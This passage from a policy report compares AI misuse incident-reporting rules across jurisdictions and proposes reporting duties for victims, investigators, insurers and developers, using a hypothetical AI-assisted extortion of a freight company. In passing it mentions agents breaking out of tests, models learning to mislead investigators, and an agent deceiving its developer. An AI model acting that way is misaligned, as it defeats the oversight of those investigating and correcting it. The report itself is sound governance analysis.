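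The EU's rule comes closer to requiring a report, but the victim and the damage were in the United States, so a developer would probably conclude that it had nothing to report to the AI Office. If the freight company were in Rotterdam, the theft of its drivers' data and the ransom might amount to a serious cybersecurity breach or serious harm to property. But the developer doesn't know that the company paid, and has only the intruder's files and messages as evidence that the attack worked. It could ask the company, but the EU rules do not clearly require it to.

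China's rule would cover the intruder's conduct but not this developer, assuming the developer does not offer its service to the public in mainland China. The US federal practices do not apply, because the intruder told the model what to do. The intruder also operated the agent, so the limits the definition is meant to protect would have been the intruder's own.

The White House process might eventually cover the case, depending on how Michael's team defines an incident. Until then, the developer can ban the account without telling the freight company and still comply with every AI reporting rule that applies to it.

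| | California | New York | EU | China | US federal practices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status in late 2026 | In force | In force from January 2027 | In force | In force | Voluntary |
| Who reports | Frontier developers | Frontier developers active in the state | Developers of models with systemic risk | Providers of public generative AI services | Mainly organisations training or testing capable agents |
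| Trigger | Catastrophic harm, some deaths or injuries, or dangerous deception by a model | Same as California | Death or other serious harm, direct or indirect | A user's illegal activity | Significant uninstructed actions by an agent, or a near miss |
| Whether misuse by a user counts | Rarely | Rarely | Yes, if the harm is serious | Yes | No, if the user or an attacker directed it |
| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code | None in the rule on users | None that binds developers |
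| Who reads the report | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services | AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate | Relevant authorities | NIST, the NSA and CISA |
| What stays secret | Reports are exempt from records requests | Same as California | Trade secrets and other confidential material | Trade secrets and personal information | Whatever the developer chooses to withhold |
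| What the public may see | Anonymised annual summary from 2027 | Anonymised annual summary from 2028 | No required summary | No required summary | Whatever the developer publishes |
| Hugging Face breach | Below the threshold, according to the state | Same definition, not yet in force | OpenAI notified the authorities | Outside the rule on users | Fits the definition, but came first |
| Freight company's case | Not reportable | Not reportable | Probably not reportable | Outside its territory | Excluded |

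## Proposals for AI misuse, and the objections to them

Researchers and industry groups have proposed several ways to get developers, victims and insurers to share more of what they know. Most of the proposals were designed for either ordinary data breaches or AI agents that misbehave without instructions, so they need adapting for cases where a person uses a model for extortion.

### Wider mandatory reporting

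In GovAI's brief of September 2026, Zaheed Kara recommends that US states and the EU make developers report near misses as well as harm, including events during training, testing and internal use. Developers would have to preserve specified data, plan how to fix each failure, and prove that they had done so. Independent investigators would examine the most serious cases, and the lessons would go to the whole industry. To encourage early and candid reports, governments would pilot safe harbours, which give a developer some legal protection for what it discloses.

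Near misses matter because they are much more common than disasters. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) examines nine US industries and cites a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and fewer than 1% caused major harm. A rule that required reports only after major harm would miss almost all such incidents.

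GovAI's examples are agents that broke out of tests, so applying its brief to criminal users is an inference. The duty to preserve data extends easily to misuse by criminals. According to TinyFish's *what the evidence list actually defines*, the SAFE framework for AI agents is backed by more than 120 organisations and names nine kinds of evidence to keep, including prompts, tool calls and human approvals. A record of approvals would show whether a person supervised an attack, which can determine whether California's law applies. But the more data a developer keeps, the more private conversations a theft would expose. A developer could limit that risk by keeping only the records of accounts it bans for serious crimes and deleting them after a few years.

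Safe harbours are harder to defend, because a careless developer could report its own failure and escape the consequences. The law could avoid this by protecting only the report, so that a regulator could not quote it against the developer but could still demand the original logs and act on them. An earlier plan, IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, includes safe harbours as an option if governments build reporting into regulation. Without such regulation, developers could pay a deposit before joining a reporting scheme and get it back in stages for taking part in good faith.

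Some politicians doubt that new duties are necessary. Johnson (2026), in *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation*, reported that at a House hearing on 2 December 2026, Democrats wanted new guardrails for AI companies, while Republicans complained that the government was not enforcing existing laws. White, in *US House subcommittee weighs AI policy options amid growing cyber incidents*, also describes members who thought current law might be enough. Misuse such as extortion and hacking is already a crime, but police cannot investigate a crime that nobody has told them about, and the developer may be the only one that knows about the intruder's other four targets.

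An independent investigator could compare the developer's logs with the victim's to judge how much AI contributed to a crime. A government could pick the few most serious cases to investigate and add a small random sample, so that investigators also see ordinary crimes.

### Fewer and clearer triggers

The Frontier Model Forum wants mandatory reporting to be narrower. In a May 2026 brief, it asks for definitions that every company would apply in the same way, tied to concrete thresholds or types of harm and written with advice from the companies that must report. Companies would share information about most other events voluntarily. The Forum also warns that a tight deadline produces unreliable reports if it is based on the assumption that the developer already knows the cause, and that an authority needs staff to act on the reports it receives.

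Experience in other industries supports the request for precision. Wei and Heim report that when US rules left it unclear which defect documents car makers had to hand over, manufacturers denied defects or gave confusing answers, and one later recalled its cars for a fault it had denied. But precision can take a long time. Four years after Congress passed the cyber-reporting act, the United States still had no settled definition of a reportable incident, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026).

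The Forum's main worry is noise, and whether it is justified depends on which events developers must report. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that near misses in healthcare are up to 300 times as common as harm. At that ratio, a developer with ten harmful cases a year would have up to 3,000 near misses. NASA handles aviation reports for about $24 each, so handling these would cost up to about $72,000, which a government can easily afford. But if the developer also had to report 3,000 blocked jailbreaks a day, it would file more than a million reports a year, few of which would help anyone, at a cost of about $26 million.

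Voluntary sharing may not cover what a narrow mandate leaves out. The Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) found it unclear how the Forum's own sharing agreement works in practice. US railways offer a discouraging precedent. Only 23 of 800 companies joined their confidential scheme, which NASA runs and which is modelled on aviation's, and some of those later left because they thought it ineffective.

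A narrow trigger can also require knowledge that nobody has yet, as Arnold and Llerena (2026) argue about the Hugging Face breach in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. To decide whether state law required a report, OpenAI would have had to establish whether its agents had deceived it and whether this raised the risk of a catastrophe. Officials need a report partly to answer such questions. Arnold and Llerena would require a simple notice first and a thorough report after the company has dealt with the incident. This would also address the Forum's complaint about deadlines.

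A reporting trigger for misuse can be both precise and low if it relies on facts in the developer's own logs. For example, a developer might have to report when a user's files appear to come from an identifiable organisation and the user has asked for help to extort it. This test would exclude a novelist who asked for a fictional ransom note. The freight company's intruder would meet it on the day one of the developer's employees read the conversations, even though the developer did not know whether the company had paid.

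### A privilege for breach investigations

Rules for developers do not cover the victim's evidence. If the freight company's lawyer tells the investigators to write nothing down, there will be little to compare with the developer's logs.

Schwarcz and colleagues propose a new privilege that would apply to the response to any cyber breach, regardless of who directs it. The freight company could put its IT manager in charge and still keep the investigators' analysis out of a lawsuit. The privilege would also cover messages among the company's own staff. The company would not lose the privilege by sharing, so it could give the full report to its insurer, its auditor or another haulier.

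They would consider adding a rule of evidence borrowed from the law on physical accidents. US courts generally do not let plaintiffs use a repair made after an injury to prove that the owner was at fault. Under a similar rule for breaches, the freight company could close every old account the next morning, and the drivers' lawyers could not use that to prove it was at fault.

Two earlier proposals, from the law professor Jeff Kosseff and a working group of the Sedona Conference, would also have covered security work done before a breach. Schwarcz and colleagues exclude that work from their proposal. Almost all of their interviewees said that fear of lawsuits barely affected it, and such protection might let a company hide routine security scans by having consultants run them.

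Even the narrower privilege could shield a negligent company. If its investigators concluded that it had ignored three warnings, the people whose data it lost would never see that conclusion. To address this, Schwarcz and colleagues would pair the privilege with a duty to disclose. One option is to extend the federal cyber-reporting act to all severe incidents. Reports under that act must describe the weakness the intruder exploited and the defences in place. But plaintiffs cannot use these reports in court, so this would hold companies accountable only to the government.

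A more ambitious option is to collect evidence separately from the response. An independent provider or an automated tool would copy the server logs, disk images and files, and plaintiffs could obtain them. The drivers' lawyers would receive the login records showing that a former employee's account still worked, but not the investigators' opinion of the company's security. They would have to pay their own expert to interpret the records, although some tools can already write part of the analysis. For AI misuse, the collection should include any scripts the intruder left behind, because an AI developer could recognise them.

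The privilege and the duty to disclose need to become law together. Passing only the privilege would probably improve investigations but leave outsiders with less information than they can obtain now. Plaintiffs would lose less than it seems, because most breaches never lead to a lawsuit. But Schwarcz and colleagues accept that the threat of a lawsuit encourages companies to protect data.

### Reports from victims, users and outsiders

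Wei and Heim recommend collecting reports from everyone likely to know about an incident, including users, victims and independent researchers. They found that information about incidents in other industries is usually scattered among different sources. In the FAA's database of aircraft collisions with wildlife, for example, air traffic staff supplied only 7% of the reports, but they added details to another 7% that had come from someone else.

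People tend to complain to whoever is closest to them. In a European Commission poll that Wei and Heim cite, consumers with a faulty product told the seller or service provider 81% of the time, the manufacturer 26% and a government agency 10%. A victim of AI misuse has no seller to complain to, because the attacker was the customer. The freight company also does not know which developer to ask.

A single public desk would solve that problem. The US National Response Center already takes reports of pollution, railway accidents and suspicious activity at sea, and passes each to the right agency. An AI desk could take the freight company's suspicious scripts and ask every large developer to search its records for them. This extends Wei and Heim's example, since they do not propose such a search.

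Outsiders would send many mistaken reports and a few malicious ones. Most victims cannot tell whether a message or script came from a model. The desk could filter out most complaints that nobody could investigate by asking for a file, an address or a copy of the message before it contacted a developer. It should know who sent each report so that staff can ask for more evidence, but it should keep the name confidential.

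Downloadable (open-weight) models make these reports more important. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) argues that their developers often cannot see what people do with them. It cites a June 2026 experiment in which University of Toronto researchers showed that freely available models could run a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads. Yet California and New York put duties only on the companies that develop models, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*.

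Matias and Zhang want reporting to cover the whole chain of deployment, which could include companies that host a model, adapt it or build products on it. They also recommend making reports less burdensome to file and setting standards for conflicts of interest. They warn that some models learn in training to mislead investigators. This applies to misuse too, so an investigator should check an agent's own account of a crime against its logs.

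A criminal who runs a downloaded model on a home computer has no host or supplier who could notice the misuse. Reports from victims and their investigators are then the only source of information, and they may never show which model the criminal used. Wider reporting reduces this gap but doesn't close it. Without wider reporting, however, misuse would come to light only when it involved models that a company monitors.

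### Contracts that forbid a warning

Wei and Heim warn that manufacturers have used confidential settlements to keep dangerous defects from the public, and suggest that AI reporting rules account for this loophole. One possible remedy, inferred from their warning rather than proposed by them, is a law that voids any contract term that forbids reporting a serious misuse incident to an authority or an approved sharing body. California's SB 53 already does something similar for certain employees of frontier developers who report catastrophic dangers.

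The law could leave other kinds of secrecy in place. The freight company's customer could tell the freight industry's sharing centre how the intruder got in, but could not tell a journalist the size of the settlement. A researcher who found a way past one developer's safeguards could warn a second developer through the sharing body, but could not publish the method.

Companies might object that they settle partly to buy silence, and that without it they would pay less or go to court. That could happen in some cases. But a private warning about an old password harms a company much less than publicity does, so most would probably still prefer to settle.

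Contracts can also require companies to share information about incidents. Card-industry rules require a company that loses card data to let a certified investigator examine the breach, and the findings go to the industry's standards council. Some suppliers must tell their business customers about a breach by a fixed deadline. Lawyers told Schwarcz and colleagues that they usually answer such customers with short spoken updates, which suggests that a contract should specify what the supplier must hand over.

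Investigators who rely on law firms for work may keep quiet even if their contracts let them speak. A legal duty to report would give them a good excuse to speak, so the duty and the contract terms work better together.

### Claims data from insurers

Insurers could supply the figures missing from news stories and developers' reports, but they would first have to record them. Kenneally (2025), in *Artificial Insurance*, argues that insurers have little history of AI claims and still assess customers with general cyber questionnaires. They may therefore be covering AI losses without pricing them. The paper relies more on expert judgement than on claims files, because the files contain little about AI.

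Kenneally looks mainly to the market for a solution, but one could infer from the problem Kenneally describes that insurers should have a legal duty to pool claims data. Under such a duty, each insurer would record whether investigators had confirmed that the attacker used AI, suspected it, looked and found no sign of it, or never checked. The last option is essential because without it, an insurer would count thousands of unexamined claims as crimes without AI.

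A pool can also reveal a pattern that no single insurer would notice. Suppose an attacker uses the same AI-written tool against 30 companies, and ten insurers each cover three of them. An insurer could easily mistake its own three similar claims for chance, but would not if it saw all 30 in the pool.

Insurers compete on how well they judge risk, so a large one has good reason not to give its data to smaller rivals. It may also lose customers if it asks more questions than its competitors. Insurers told Schwarcz and colleagues that their ability to demand forensic reports would depend partly on whether competitors did the same. A duty on all insurers would remove that disadvantage, and state regulators could enforce it because they license insurers. The pool could return only totals, so that no company saw a rival's files.

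Better data might also improve security. Kenneally notes that companies adopted multi-factor logins much faster once cyber insurers began to require them. If pooled claims showed that forgotten accounts caused a third of AI-assisted break-ins, an insurer could make closing them a condition of cover. Insurance data would still leave out companies without a cyber policy.

### What reports could give away

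Reports of misuse can teach attackers, because a full account of how someone got past a safeguard is close to a set of instructions for doing it again. Wei and Heim suggest that sharing such details may carry the same risks as sharing software flaws. But different readers need different details. A target needs the intruder's addresses, another developer needs the method, and the public needs neither while the method still works. Arnold and Llerena also accept that some information is dangerous, but point out that outside experts quickly raised useful questions about the Hugging Face breach because they could discuss it in public.

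Users also have reason to worry. People tell AI models about their health, their marriages and their employers, and a broad reporting duty would encourage developers to read more of these conversations and send them to officials. Restricting the duty to a narrow list of crimes would help, as would limiting reports to a summary and technical traces unless a court orders the full conversation. Some innocent people would still come under suspicion, so developers should have a trained employee review each account before reporting it. They should also tell the user afterwards, unless this would endanger someone or harm an investigation.

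Even a sensible reporting duty could be too much for small victims. Wei and Heim count at least 45 federal requirements for reporting cyber incidents across 22 agencies. A bakery with 12 employees should not have to learn any of them during an attack. Its investigator or insurer handles such cases every week and could file one short form for it. If it has neither, reporting could be voluntary.

### Who would report what

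Each party should report what it already knows, so that nobody has to investigate further just to file a report. The table combines parts of these proposals on that basis. The reporting duties would apply to intrusion, extortion and large frauds. A developer's duty would begin once it had good evidence that a user had attacked an identifiable target or was about to.

| | What to report | To whom | How fast | Protection | What becomes public |
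|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Victim | How the intruder got in, what they took, any ransom | CISA | 72 hours, or 24 hours after a payment | No use of the report in lawsuits or by regulators; small companies exempt | Anonymised totals and common weaknesses |
| Investigator | Technical traces, the cause, and whether anyone checked for AI | CISA, and a body that matches traces | Traces in 72 hours; cause within 30 days of closing the case | Privilege for the analysis; no contract can forbid the report | Methods and causes, without names |
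| Insurer | Size and cause of the loss, and one of the four answers about AI | A claims pool that state regulators supervise | Every three months | No policyholders' names; rivals see only totals | Yearly figures on losses and AI's share of them |
| Developer | Likely targets, account traces, how the user got past the safeguards | Targets and CISA; safeguard details to other developers | 24 hours to targets, 72 hours to CISA, full report in 60 days | No use of the report in lawsuits; limits on what recipients may do with it | Number of cases and of accounts reviewed; safeguard failures once fixed |

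In every row, courts and regulators could still obtain the original logs. This separates learning from punishment. Wei and Heim found that other industries rarely manage to combine the two in one system.

There is reasonable evidence for making reports compulsory and for protecting them. According to one analysis, device makers that are required to report supply about 90% of the reports in the main US database of problems with drugs and medical devices. In a survey of healthcare workers, 72% of doctors said they would be more likely to report an incident if plaintiffs could not obtain the report, although people do not always do what they say they would in surveys. The interviews with breach lawyers show that fear of lawsuits keeps people from writing down findings, but these interviews all come from one research project.

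The deadlines and the choice of CISA are both judgements. Twenty-four hours is soon enough for a target to change its passwords and gives a developer time to check a name, but no study shows that it is better than 48. Wei and Heim found that people trust an agency more if it cannot punish them, which favours CISA over a regulator, but CISA has lost many of its staff. There is also no good evidence on whether compulsory reports would reduce AI misuse. China already requires AI companies to report users who break the law, but it does not require a public summary that would show whether this helps.

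### The freight company under these duties

On Monday morning the freight company finds the extortion message and calls its insurer. It still hires a lawyer. But the new privilege does not depend on the lawyer, so the IT manager hires the investigators directly and asks for a written report. The company pays the ransom on Wednesday. On Thursday morning it sends CISA one report covering both the theft and the payment.

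The investigators send in the intruder's login address and the bitcoin address from the demand. CISA passes both to the large AI developers on Friday. None of them finds a match, because the intruder used a different connection for the AI account and added the bitcoin address by hand after the model had drafted the demand.

The developer flags the account two weeks later and then has 24 hours to warn the targets. The draft message names the freight company, and the folder names identify two of the other businesses, so an employee calls all three. The remaining two folder names are abbreviations. CISA's analysts match one to a report from a furniture maker but cannot identify the other, so that business gets no warning.

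The developer's records confirm that its model wrote the scripts, and the investigators put this in their report. The company gives a copy to its insurer, which records the claim as involving confirmed use of AI. The other five companies in the Frontier Model Forum's agreement learn that the intruder posed as a security tester. The customer whose rates leaked still signs a confidential settlement, but it may tell the freight industry's sharing centre about the old password. If the drivers sue, their lawyers can obtain the login records but not the investigators' report.

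The freight company still loses its files and $180,000, because it had left an old password active and no reporting rule would have cancelled that password. Reporting helps the businesses that received a warning and other hauliers that check their own accounts.

If the intruder had used a downloaded model on a private computer, no developer would have called. The investigators would have recorded that they suspected AI wrote the scripts, and the insurer would have entered the claim as "suspected". The other four businesses would have had to discover the intruder themselves, unless CISA had published the login address and they had searched their records for it.
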